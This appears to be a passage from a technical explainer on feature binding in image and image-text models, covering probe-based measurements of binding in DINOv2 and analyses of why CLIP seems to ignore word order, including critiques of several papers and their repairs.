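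Researchers usually investigate this by training a probe on the vector. A linear probe may fail because the vector doesn't contain the binding at all, as in a collision, which no readout can undo, or because the vector contains the binding in a form that a linear readout can't extract.

### Binding that a linear readout cannot find

Suppose every scene has one object on the left and one on the right. One is red and the other blue, and one is a square and the other a circle. The code has two coordinates. The first is 1 if the left object is red and −1 if it is blue, and the second is 1 if the left object is a square and −1 if it is a circle.

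| Left object | Right object | Code | Product of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| red square | blue circle | (1, 1) | 1 |
| blue circle | red square | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| red circle | blue square | (1, −1) | −1 |
| blue square | red circle | (−1, 1) | −1 |

The red object is the square in the first two scenes and the circle in the last two. The product of the coordinates shows which shape is red in every scene, so the code contains the binding.

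A linear readout computes a score a + bx + cy from the coordinates x and y, and outputs "square" if the score is above some threshold. The scores of the first two scenes sum to 2a, as do those of the last two. The first pair therefore can't both be above the threshold while the second pair are both below it, so any linear readout gets at least one of the four scenes wrong. If the readout has to give probabilities, the best it can do is output 50% for every scene. Someone who relied on a linear probe would wrongly conclude that the code contains no information about the binding, even though the code fully determines it.

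### Measuring binding in bits

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, proposed a measure of how much binding a vector contains and applied it to DINOv2-Large, an image model trained without labels. They describe a scene by two lists. The feature code F records which colours and shapes are present, and the object code O records which combinations are present, such as "red square". Their measure is the mutual information between the object code and the vector Z,

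I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z),

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before seeing the vector and H(O | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits.

Some of this information is only about which features are present. Knowing that a scene has no red in it, for example, rules out every red object. The object code determines the feature code, so one can remove this part by subtraction:

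I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z).

The test images used 8 colours and 8 shapes, giving 64 possible objects. For each image, the researchers chose six colours and six shapes at random. They then picked 18 of the 36 combinations, with every chosen colour and shape appearing at least once, and placed them at random without overlap. Once the colours and shapes are fixed, there are 8,058,525,440 ways to pick the 18 objects, or 32.9 bits of uncertainty. The choice of colours and shapes adds 7.0 bits in the test set, so H(O) is 39.9 bits.

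To estimate the remaining uncertainty, they trained a separate probe for each possible object. Each probe was given the vector and told which objects earlier in a fixed list were present, and it output the probability that its own object was present. The sum of the probes' losses estimates H(O | Z). They trained the probes on 39,200 images and tested them on 9,800 others, whose sets of colours and shapes did not occur in training, so the probes could not succeed by memorising scenes.

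Each probe was a linear model, a quadratic model, or a four-layer neural network. The quadratic probes also used products of pairs of coordinates, like the product in the example above.

The researchers also tested the patch vectors with a probe that takes a weighted average of them and applies a quadratic readout to the result. The weights depend on the target object, so the probe can select the relevant patches before combining them.

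| Vectors and probe | Remaining uncertainty about objects (bits) | Information about objects (bits) | Beyond which features are present (bits) | Share of the possible 32.9 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token, linear | 34.2 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 0.8% |
| Summary token, quadratic | 22.0 | 17.9 | 12.5 | 37.9% |
| Summary token, deep network | 20.6 | 19.4 | 13.9 | 42.4% |
| Patch vectors, selective average | 3.1 | 36.8 | 31.0 | 94.1% |

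The first two rows show the same contrast as the four-scene example. Linear probes extract almost nothing from the summary token beyond the features present, while quadratic probes extract 12.5 bits. The deep network has about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic probe but extracts only 1.4 bits more. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the binding information in the summary token is quadratic and that the token encodes less than half of the total.

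The patch vectors do far better. When an object was present, its probe nearly always gave the most weight to the patch where the object was. This fits an earlier result in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, where a probe predicted from two patches' vectors whether the patches belonged to the same object. With DINOv2-Large it was right 90.2% of the time, 17.6 percentage points above the baseline. Huang and colleagues instead asked which features belong together.

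### Why a probe can understate the information

A probe's loss is the true uncertainty H(O | Z) plus a penalty for the difference between the probe's probabilities and the correct ones. The penalty is never negative, so H(O) minus the loss can be lower than the true information but not higher, apart from sampling error. The penalty is large if the probe is too simple, as with the linear probe in the four-scene example, or has too little training data. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) makes the same point about linear probes in general, whose limited capacity makes their estimates too low.

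This is an argument for powerful probes. The usual objection is that they may memorise their training data, so *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends reporting accuracy and complexity together. The table does roughly this and is more informative than any single row.

The linear figure of 0.3 bits needs care because it mixes two kinds of probe. Huang and colleagues took the 5.7 bits that linear probes found about the objects and subtracted the 5.4 bits that *quadratic* probes found about the features. Linear probes found only 2.6 bits about the features, and subtracting that instead leaves 3.1 bits. Both results are far below 12.5, but they differ by a factor of about ten.

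The zero point of the scale is also a problem. A probe that ignores its input and gives every object its average probability of 18/64 has a loss of about 54.9 bits over 64 objects. That is 15 bits more than H(O), so its estimated information would be −15 bits. To reach zero, a probe has to learn the rules by which the researchers composed the images, such as the limit of six colours. Linear probes are probably bad at this, and their low score partly reflects it. Probes that received the earlier answers but no vector would have shown how large this effect is, but the paper doesn't report any.

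The figures for information beyond feature presence are also not strict lower bounds, because they come from subtracting the probes' estimate of the feature information, which may be too low. The feature information can't exceed 7.0 bits, so subtracting all 7.0 gives safe lower bounds of about 12 bits for the summary token and 29.8 for the patch vectors.

The total information in the summary token is harder to determine. The image model gives each picture a vector of real numbers, and two different pictures will rarely get exactly the same one. If no two do, the vector determines the picture and therefore the objects, and the mutual information is the full 39.9 bits. The claim that the token encodes less than half of the binding information assumes, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, that the deep network is close to the best possible readout. They measured how much a probe of that size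 can extract after training on 39,200 images. They also note that the image model itself may not use everything a probe can find.

The experiment is good evidence that linear readouts miss a lot of information about the objects, though whether that information is binding is a separate question. It provides little evidence that the summary token lacks the binding.

### What counts alone reveal

Huang and colleagues subtract the information provided by which features are present, but a plain sum of feature vectors also depends on how many times each feature occurs. If a scene has five red objects and one blue one, a red square is more likely than a blue square, even without knowing which features go together.

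The paper considers only a weaker version of this problem. It points out that a probe that predicts every combination of the present features exists would be right 71.9% of the time, no better than one that always predicts "absent". Neither the main experiments nor the appendices control for counts.

The paper describes its images in enough detail to calculate how much difference this could make. The figures in the next few paragraphs come from that calculation, not from Huang and colleagues.

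The six colours and six shapes of a scene can be represented as the rows and columns of a 6 by 6 grid, with 18 of the 36 squares filled. There are C(36, 18) = 9,075,135,300 ways to choose the filled squares, or 33.1 bits. Requiring every colour and shape to appear reduces this to the 32.9 bits given above. The row totals are the colour counts and the column totals are the shape counts. A bag-of-words code determines only these totals.

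In the most balanced scenes, every colour and every shape occurs three times. There are 297,200 grids with these totals, which leaves 18.2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the counts therefore removes about 15 bits.

Balanced totals are the most common, so they are also the least informative. For the average over all scenes, a normal approximation is good enough. The six colour counts have to add up to 18, so only five of them can vary freely, and their entropy is approximately

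(5/2) log₂(2πe × 54/35) − ½ log₂ 6 = 10.5 bits,

where 54/35 is the variance in each free direction and the last term corrects for the fixed total. The shape counts have the same entropy and are almost independent of the colour counts, which gives 21.0 bits altogether. Requiring every colour and shape to appear lowers this to about 20.3. Of the 32.9 bits, then, the counts supply about 20.3 on average, and only the remaining 12.6 are about how colours and shapes are paired.

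The summary token contains 13.9 bits, well below 20.3, so a vector that recorded only counts, and did so imperfectly, could produce the same result. The experiment also can't rule out that nearly all of the 13.9 bits are about pairing, in which case the token would contain a good deal of binding.

The patch vectors' 31.0 bits are 10.7 more than counts can supply, and even the safe lower bound of 29.8 bits is 9.5 more. The patch vectors must therefore contain most of the information about pairing.

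### Why counts would favour quadratic probes

The success of the quadratic probes might seem to be evidence for binding, since decoding the four-scene example requires a product. Huang and colleagues also tried a quadratic probe with shared weights, which uses the same weights for red in every red object and the same weights for square in every square. It had a sixth of the parameters and its loss was only 2.4 bits higher. They take this as a strong sign that the token encodes objects as conjunctions of a colour and a shape.

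But the same kind of probe is also good at using counts. If red and square each occur twice in a scene, the chance that a red square is present is about 15%. It is 50% if each occurs three times and 85% if each occurs four times. The chance is zero when either feature is absent.

A linear readout can't fit the chance that a scene contains a red square, because it can only add the evidence from the number of red objects and the number of squares. Compare three scenes, one with six squares and no red objects, one with six red objects and no squares, and one with three of each. A red square is impossible in the first two and has a 50% chance in the third. The third pair of counts is halfway between the first two, so its linear score is too, and at least one of the first two scenes must score at least as high as the third. Multiplying the counts gives 0, 0 and 9, which ranks the scenes correctly.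 A quadratic probe with shared weights can compute this product by estimating the red count with one set of weights and the square count with another.

Counts are even more useful because the probes have access to earlier answers. If a scene has three red objects and the earlier answers include all three, every later red object must be absent. Without the earlier answers, the quadratic probes' loss rose by 5.3 bits, as expected if they were using counts, though the earlier answers would also help for other reasons.

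The linear results rule out the simplest version of this explanation, in which the summary token is a clean bag-of-words code, a sum of linearly independent feature vectors. A linear readout can recover every count from such a sum, and a feature is present exactly when its count is at least one. Linear probes would then identify the features present with almost no loss, but in the experiment they left 4.4 of the 7.0 bits unresolved. They should also have done better on objects, because a linear readout can subtract the red objects already listed from the total number of reds. The summary token may still hold counts in a noisy or nonlinear form.

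Huang and colleagues also tested rendered three-dimensional scenes, moving the camera to vary how much objects hid one another. For a vector made of the summary token and the average patch vector, the share of possible information beyond feature presence rose from 45.0% in the most crowded view to 58.7% in the clearest. They conclude that occlusion makes binding harder, but hidden objects are also harder to count, so the difference may partly reflect counts.

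### Scenes with two objects

Counts give much less information about which objects are present when there are only two, so small scenes are a better test. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained linear probes on a smaller version of DINOv2, using pairs of objects in eight colours and three shapes. A scene was correct only if the probe gave both objects present higher scores than every absent one. Accuracy was about 97% for flat shapes and 92% for three-dimensional ones.

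A pure count code could not do this. Each set has 576 scenes, one for every ordered pair of objects. In 336 of them, the two objects differ in both colour and shape, so exchanging their colours gives different objects with the same counts. A readout that has only the counts can be right on at most half of these scenes, so its accuracy is at most 71% even if it is right on all the others.

For two-object scenes, then, the model's single vector contains binding that a linear readout can find. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that linear probes also find binding in the separate image and text vectors of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Finding binding with a linear probe doesn't show that training produced it. On another set of two-object scenes, where counts alone would allow at most 50%, linear probes reached 71% on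 an image network with random weights.

Uselis and colleagues also found why linear probes succeed. They estimated a vector for each object by averaging the vectors of the scenes that contain it. The sum of the vectors for a scene's two objects accounted for 78% to 88% of the variance in DINOv2's scene vectors. The code is therefore approximately a sum of terms for whole objects, such as "red square", rather than for separate colours and shapes. Such terms are a kind of role-specific feature, and their sum distinguishes the two pairings.

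This also suggests why linear probes did so badly on scenes with 18 objects. In a sum of object vectors, each object adds crosstalk to the measurement of the others. By the formula that Garg and colleagues use, going from two objects to 18 would multiply the number of dimensions needed by 81. A linear readout could therefore decode this kind of code easily in the two-object experiment but barely at all in the 18-object one.

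Another result fits poorly with the idea that the summary token combines colours and shapes systematically. Uselis and colleagues trained networks to predict a scene's vector from a description of its objects, then tested them on unseen combinations of features. Probes could identify the colours and shapes from the predicted vectors, but for image models they identified the objects less than 20% of the time. A formula that multiplies feature vectors did no better. These predictions should work if DINOv2 combines colour and shape by a simple rule. The success of the probe with shared weights does not establish such a rule, because the probe would also have worked on counts. The two experiments used different scenes and model sizes, so this comparison is only suggestive.

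### Swapping features while keeping the counts

The direct way to separate binding from counts in a crowded scene is to swap features between two objects, which leaves every count unchanged. Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, did this with SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Each image had one target, a circle or triangle in one of three colours, among 10 to 50 other objects. A probe had to identify the target's colour and shape. The researchers then swapped the target's colour, shape or both with those of another object, and counted a pair as correct only if the probe was right about both images.

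A small neural network got 3.2% of the pairs right from the model's summary vector and 3.5% from the plain average of the patch vectors. Independent guesses would get 2.8%. When it weighted the patches with a learned query before averaging them, it got 93.5%, close to the 99.3% for a readout given the target's location. All of these readouts were at least 99.6% accurate when the target was alone in the image.

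The probes on the pooled vectors seem to have relied on counts of each shape. Each scene included one to three decoys with the target's shape and one to three with the other candidate shape, all in colours that the target never had. Counting the target itself, its shape was therefore usually the more common of the two. Going from one decoy of the target's shape to three raised the accuracy of the probe on the averaged vector by 28.4 percentage points on single images, and going from one decoy of the other shape to three lowered it by 24.9. The probe that selected patches was almost unaffected.

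In at least some pairs, the two images have different pooled vectors, because the probes could not have got a pair right if both images had the same vector.

The differences are small, however. If each patch vector depended only on the object in that patch, a swap would change the average by the mixed difference divided by 729, the number of patches. Michalkiewicz and colleagues found that changing irrelevant objects affected the averaged vector 7 to 15 times as much as changing the target did, depending on how crowded the scene was. For the selective readout, the ratio was only about 0.3. A more powerful probe, or one trained on more data, might extract more from the pooled vectors.

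The target's small size does not fully explain the earlier result. In a second task, all the objects were black and the target was half as large. The researchers changed its shape from circle to triangle or back, which also changed the counts. Now 53.6% of pairs were correct using the summary vector and 58.9% using the average, compared with 25% for guessing. The tasks differ in other ways, but this result would be expected if the pooled vectors preserve counts better than pairings.

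The researchers also used photographs that contained two objects of the same kind in different colours, and asked about each object, as in "What color is the above animal?" A classifier that received the question and the summary vector answered both questions correctly for 3.8% of the pairs, compared with 2.3% for one that received only the question. Using the question to select patches raised the share to 17.0%. Even a readout that was given the location to read from reached only 33.0%, which Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute largely to inaccurate labels and to objects with more than one colour.

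## Image-text matching models that seem to ignore word order

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, scores how well a caption fits a picture. One network, the image encoder, turns the picture into a vector i. Another, the text encoder, turns the caption into a vector t with the same number of coordinates. Both vectors have length one, so the score, their inner product i · t, is the cosine of the angle between them. Because neither encoder uses the other's input, a search engine can compute the vectors for millions of pictures in advance and compare them with the vector for a new caption.

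CLIP gives each picture and each caption a single vector, as the theorem's first assumption requires. It often chooses the wrong caption when two captions contain the same words in different orders, and many papers describe it as behaving like a bag-of-words model. Most of the evidence supports an explanation other than the permutation-invariance argument, although that argument seems the obvious one.

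### The test that gave CLIP its reputation

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduces ARO, a benchmark with more than 50,000 test cases. Its relation cases pair a photograph with two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Its attribute cases swap the properties of two things, as in "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". The caption with the higher score is taken as the model's answer. A further task uses photographs from two standard collections, COCO and Flickr30k, and the model has to pick the original caption from among four versions with the words rearranged.

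| Model | Relations | Attributes | Original caption, COCO | Original caption, Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59% | 62% | 46% | 60% |
| BLIP | 59% | 88% | 32% | 37% |
| X-VLM | 73% | 87% | 36% | 47% |
| FLAVA | 24% | 73% | 4% | 13% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

These models had done well on the usual test, retrieval, in which a model must find a picture's caption among thousands of others. Yuksekgonul and colleagues showed that models need little information about word order to do this. CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of COCO pictures, and for 34.1% after the researchers shuffled all the words in every caption. BLIP's score fell only from 81.4% to 69.0%.

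They trace the problem to training, which is also a retrieval task. Training takes a large batch of captioned pictures and adjusts CLIP's encoders so that each picture scores highest with its own caption. The loss for a picture is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the scores assign to the right caption. A bag-of-words code can bring this loss close to zero if no other caption in the batch has the same words. If the batch also contained the caption with its words swapped, such a code would give both captions the same score, so p would be at most one half and the loss at least one bit. Ordinary batches rarely contain such pairs, so encoding word order does little to reduce the loss.

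This explains why CLIP might not have learned to use word order, but not what its vectors contain.

### Three causes of the same behaviour

Let t₁ be the vector for "an orange square and a blue triangle" and t₂ the vector for "a blue square and an orange triangle". Let i₁ and i₂ be the vectors for the matching pictures. The model chooses correctly for both pictures if i₁ · (t₁ − t₂) is positive and i₂ · (t₁ − t₂) is negative. Subtracting one from the other gives a necessary condition:

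(i₁ − i₂) · (t₁ − t₂) > 0.

One way to fail is a collision, where the product is zero because t₁ = t₂ or because the two pictures have the same vector.

Another way is misalignment, in which both differences exist but the comparison doesn't use them. Suppose the vectors, before scaling to length one, are

- i₁ = (3, 1, 0) and i₂ = (3, −1, 0)
- t₁ = (3, 0, 1) and t₂ = (3, 0, −1)

The first coordinate represents the colours and shapes present, which are the same in both pictures and both captions. The pairing is recorded in the second coordinate of the pictures' vectors and the third coordinate of the captions' vectors. A linear readout can recover the pairing from either, but each picture has a cosine of 0.9 with both captions. Swapping the captions' second and third coordinates changes the cosine to 1.0 for the right caption and 0.8 for the wrong one.

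A model can also seem to ignore word order because the test can be passed without using it. A model that encodes order perfectly could still get a good retrieval score on shuffled captions, since the words alone may be enough to identify the picture.

Three observations separate these causes. The caption test must be balanced, meaning that each caption is right for one of two pictures.

| Cause | Balanced caption test | Readout from one kind of vector | Linear map applied to the captions' vectors |
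|---|---|---|---|
| Captions collide | Fails | Fails for captions | Cannot help |
| Comparison misses the difference | Fails | Succeeds | Can help |
| Original test didn't need order | Succeeds | Succeeds | Unnecessary |

The last column is useful because if a map applied to unchanged vectors repairs the matching, the captions can't have collided.

### Whether the captions collide

The retrieval scores rule out an exact bag-of-words code in CLIP's text encoder. Shuffling the words would not change such a code, but it lowered CLIP's score by 16 percentage points. Shuffling only the nouns and adjectives lowered it by 8. FLAVA's 24% on relations is also hard to reconcile with collisions, which would give about 50%. To score much lower than that, a model has to respond to word order and usually give the wrong order the higher score.

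Two vectors can differ without encoding which attribute belongs to which object, though. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* tests for this pairing directly, using computer-generated scenes with two objects. For each kind of object, the researchers trained one linear probe to identify its colour or other attribute from the picture's vector, and another to identify it from the caption's. They tested the probes on combinations that had not occurred in training. They also tried to repair the matching by multiplying every caption's vector by one trained matrix, leaving both encoders unchanged.

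| Scenes | CLIP choosing between two captions | Probe on pictures | Probe on captions | CLIP with the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (simple shapes) | 58% | 96% | 100% | 95% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals) | 50% | 95% | 100% | 94% |

This is the pattern we would expect from misalignment. The 12% baseline that the paper gives for guessing among eight attributes is too low, and it makes the probes' scores look more impressive than they are. A readout that recovers both colours but not which object has which would be right about half the time when the colours differ.

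As a control, the researchers also trained new encoders to detect which attributes were present, without having to link them to objects. Probes still identified the right attribute 66% of the time for pictures and 85% for captions, so training an encoder only to detect attributes evidently doesn't make it discard all information about which attribute belongs to which object. The control reduces the margin specific to CLIP, especially for captions, but a probe with 100% accuracy still rules out collisions between the captions tested.

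With more objects, accuracy stayed above 80% for captions, but for pictures it fell from about 90% to about 60%.

Another of the paper's experiments is weaker evidence than it seems. It used scenes of green spheres and red cubes, half of them with a single red sphere added. A linear classifier detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, which the researchers take as evidence of binding. But the scenes have equal numbers of red objects and cubes unless the red sphere is present, which adds one red object. A bag-of-words sum contains both counts, so a linear readout can detect the red sphere by subtracting one from the other.

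In *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2022) also used simple shapes to test binding. Their two-object test is harder because the model must handle new combinations of features as well as bind features to objects. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) ran this test on two versions of CLIP, which scored 22% and 20%. Guessing would give 25%.

### Why the comparison misses the difference

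Uselis and colleagues looked for the reason by splitting CLIP's vectors into sums, as they did with DINOv2's. Vectors for single features, such as colours, accounted for 83% of the variance in the captions' vectors, and vectors for whole objects accounted for 90%. Most of a caption's vector is therefore the same after a swap, and only a small part of it distinguishes the two pairings.

That small part is enough for probes to identify the objects. When the researchers subtracted the feature vectors from the captions' vectors, the probes' accuracy fell from 100% to 6% for individual features but was still 99% for objects. Subtracting the object vectors instead reduced both accuracies to about 5%.

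They think the misalignment arises because CLIP has no simple rule for turning features into objects. As with DINOv2, the networks they trained to predict scenes' vectors rarely got the pairings right for unseen objects. If each encoder has effectively memorised its own vector for "red square", the image and text vectors may not agree, particularly for combinations that were rare or absent in training.

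Eight colours and three shapes give only 24 objects. If a scene's vector is roughly the sum of its objects' vectors, the matrix only has to map 24 caption vectors to 24 picture vectors. Because the vectors have hundreds of coordinates, some matrix can do that even if the two sets are unrelated. The matrix's success therefore shows that CLIP's vectors contain the pairing, but not that the two encoders represent pairings by a common rule or that the matrix would work for new objects.

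### The claim that no such model can work

Kang and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that if a CLIP-like model correctly represents which objects are in a picture, it cannot also represent attribute binding, spatial relations or negation. If they are right, the failure is mathematically unavoidable for any model that compares one vector per picture with one per caption by their cosine.

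The argument about binding has two steps. The first concerns a picture with two objects, whose vector should be close to the vectors x₁ and x₂ of those objects and far from those of all the others. Kang and colleagues choose the unit vector v that maximises

v · x₁ + v · x₂ − (v · x₃ + … + v · x_M),

which equals v · (2x₁ + 2x₂ − S), where S is the sum of all M object vectors. They take S to be approximately zero, so the best v points along x₁ + x₂. The second step concerns attributes. They assume that "red" adds the same vector to a car as to a ball. A red car and a black ball then have the same sum as a black car and a red ball.

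The second step applies the permutation-invariance argument to terms whose mixed difference is zero. That argument assumes an additive code, whereas Kang and colleagues try to derive one from what a good model must do. A successful derivation would extend the conclusion to every model of this type.

The derivation has gaps. The average of many random unit vectors is close to zero, but their sum usually isn't. A thousand of them add up to a vector about 32 units long, while 2x₁ + 2x₂ has a length of about 3. One can choose object vectors that cancel, but the model's task doesn't require it. More importantly, the task only requires objects that are present to score higher than absent ones. Many vectors satisfy that, not only the one that maximizes a particular formula.

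Kang and colleagues call the assumption about attributes strong and defend it by simulation. They add random noise to each object's vector and find that the vectors for the two pairings remain almost parallel. But their condition for binding requires only that the two vectors not be exactly parallel, so a model with such noise meets it. The simulation also provides little evidence about a model that has learned a systematic difference.

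The conditions for objects and for binding are compatible, as a small example shows. Its five coordinates stand for car, ball, red, black and pairing.

| Object | Vector before scaling |
|---|---|
| red car | (2, 0, 1, 0, 1) |
| black car | (2, 0, 0, 1, −1) |
| red ball | (0, 2, 1, 0, −1) |
| black ball | (0, 2, 0, 1, 1) |

The two cars have a cosine of 0.5, and no car has a cosine above 0.17 with a ball. Red objects score higher than black ones with the word "red", whose vector is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). If a scene's vector is the sum of its objects' vectors, as in the first step of Kang and colleagues' proof, a red car with a black ball gives (2, 2, 1, 1, 2), and a black car with a red ball gives (2, 2, 1, 1, −2). The two scenes have the same score with "car" and the same score with "ball", but their cosine is 0.43. A caption with the same vector as its picture would score 1, and the swapped caption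 would score 0.43. The code works because "red" changes the last coordinate in opposite directions for a car and a ball. The second step of the proof rules out this interaction.

Uselis and colleagues, who explicitly disagree with Kang and colleagues, showed that training can produce models that bind. They trained pairs of encoders from scratch. One encoder received scenes with up to two objects, written as lists of symbols, and the other received single objects or features. Each encoder turned its input into one vector of 512 coordinates, and the score was the cosine similarity between the two vectors. Every object in the test scenes was a new combination of features. The incorrect options were made by swapping features between the two objects in a scene, so recognising the features was not enough to choose correctly.

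The models learned to bind if training covered enough of the possible objects. With 400 possible objects, training had to cover about half of them, and with 2,500 or more it had to cover about 30%. With 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as coverage increased from 30% to 40%. Across about 500 models, those that handled new objects best also tended to have vectors that could be predicted by a formula that multiplies feature vectors. Results were similar when the scene encoder received images. The scenes are artificial, but one working example refutes a claim of impossibility.

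The arguments about spatial relations and negation also depend on the sum from the first step, so they inherit its gaps.

### Successors and repairs

Newer matching models still have the problem. In 2025, Kang and colleagues compared several of them, along with their own fix, the dense similarity map. The table gives accuracy in percent on four tests: Lewis and colleagues' shapes test, composite pictures from the Natural Colors Dataset, ARO's attribute cases, and WhatsUp, which tests spatial relations.

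| Model | Shapes | Natural Colors | ARO attributes | WhatsUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 22.2 | 71.3 | 61.3 | 31.9 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 20.2 | 63.1 | 61.8 | 30.5 |
| CoCa | 19.2 | 48.7 | 50.8 | 24.5 |
| BLIP | 11.1 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 24.4 |
| SigLIP | 13.3 | 53.6 | 48.4 | 26.0 |
| NegCLIP | 21.8 | 79.2 | 72.4 | 33.2 |
| Dense similarity map | 39.9 | 95.7 | 68.1 | 63.7 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |

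Scores from different papers aren't always comparable. BLIP scores 59% on ARO's attribute test here, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported 88% using a version fine-tuned on COCO.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed a repair called NegCLIP. They fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, adding to each batch a copy of every caption with two elements swapped, as well as images similar to those already in the batch. The swapped captions make word order necessary in training. Because the fine-tuning changes both encoders, it could in principle remove collisions as well as misalignment. Accuracy on ARO's relations rose from 59% to 81%. Fine-tuning on COCO without the additions raised it only to 63%, which supports their account of why CLIP hadn't learned to use order.

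The results for individual relations suggest another reason for much of the improvement.

| Relation | Test cases | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| wearing | 949 | 47% | 99% |
| on | 1,684 | 52% | 86% |
| in front of | 588 | 54% | 75% |
| behind | 574 | 56% | 29% |
| to the left of | 7,741 | 49% | 50% |
| to the right of | 7,741 | 49% | 50% |

NegCLIP does best where the wrong caption is absurd, such as one in which a shirt wears a person. It gains nothing on "left" and "right", where both captions are plausible, and which make up almost two-thirds of the relation cases. It also gets better at "in front of" but worse at "behind", as if it scored captions higher when they named a certain kind of object first, whatever the relation. A model could produce this pattern by learning which captions sound right and making little use of the picture. NegCLIP also did no better than CLIP on the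 shapes test, which fits this explanation.

A model can therefore answer some of ARO's relation cases without matching word order to the picture. SugarCrepe, a later benchmark, addresses this by using wrong captions that are fluent and make sense. NegCLIP still scored 75% on its swapped captions, compared with 62% for CLIP.

The trained matrix addresses only misalignment. A version trained on COCO scored 82% on ARO's relations and 74% on SugarCrepe's swaps, about as well as NegCLIP, although it has 262,000 trainable parameters and NegCLIP has 151 million. It may also benefit when the correct caption is more plausible than the swapped one. If all image vectors share a component, the matrix can use it to raise a caption's score by the same amount for every picture. This can't explain its success on the artificial scenes, where a caption and its swapped version are equally plausible.

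The dense similarity map uses many vectors for each text and image instead of one. Kang and colleagues keep CLIP's vectors for up to 30 text tokens and 197 image positions, and compute the cosine for every pair. They replace the rows for words such as "above" with fixed random patterns, one for each meaning, and train a small network to score the resulting grid. The theorem's first assumption doesn't hold here, so this method could work even if the summary vectors collided.

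Its success doesn't show that they do collide. Kang and colleagues also trained a small network to score pairs of summary vectors, and it scored 25.4% on WhatsUp, close to chance. They had expected this from their proof, but a network trained on about 20,000 examples can fail for many other reasons. The matrix, moreover, recovered colour pairings from the same kind of vectors.

The map also needs more storage and computation than CLIP's original score. A search engine would have to store about 200 vectors per picture instead of one, and run the scoring network for every pair of picture and caption it compares. Accuracy at naming types of flower also fell from 67.7% to 43.7% for the version trained on COCO.
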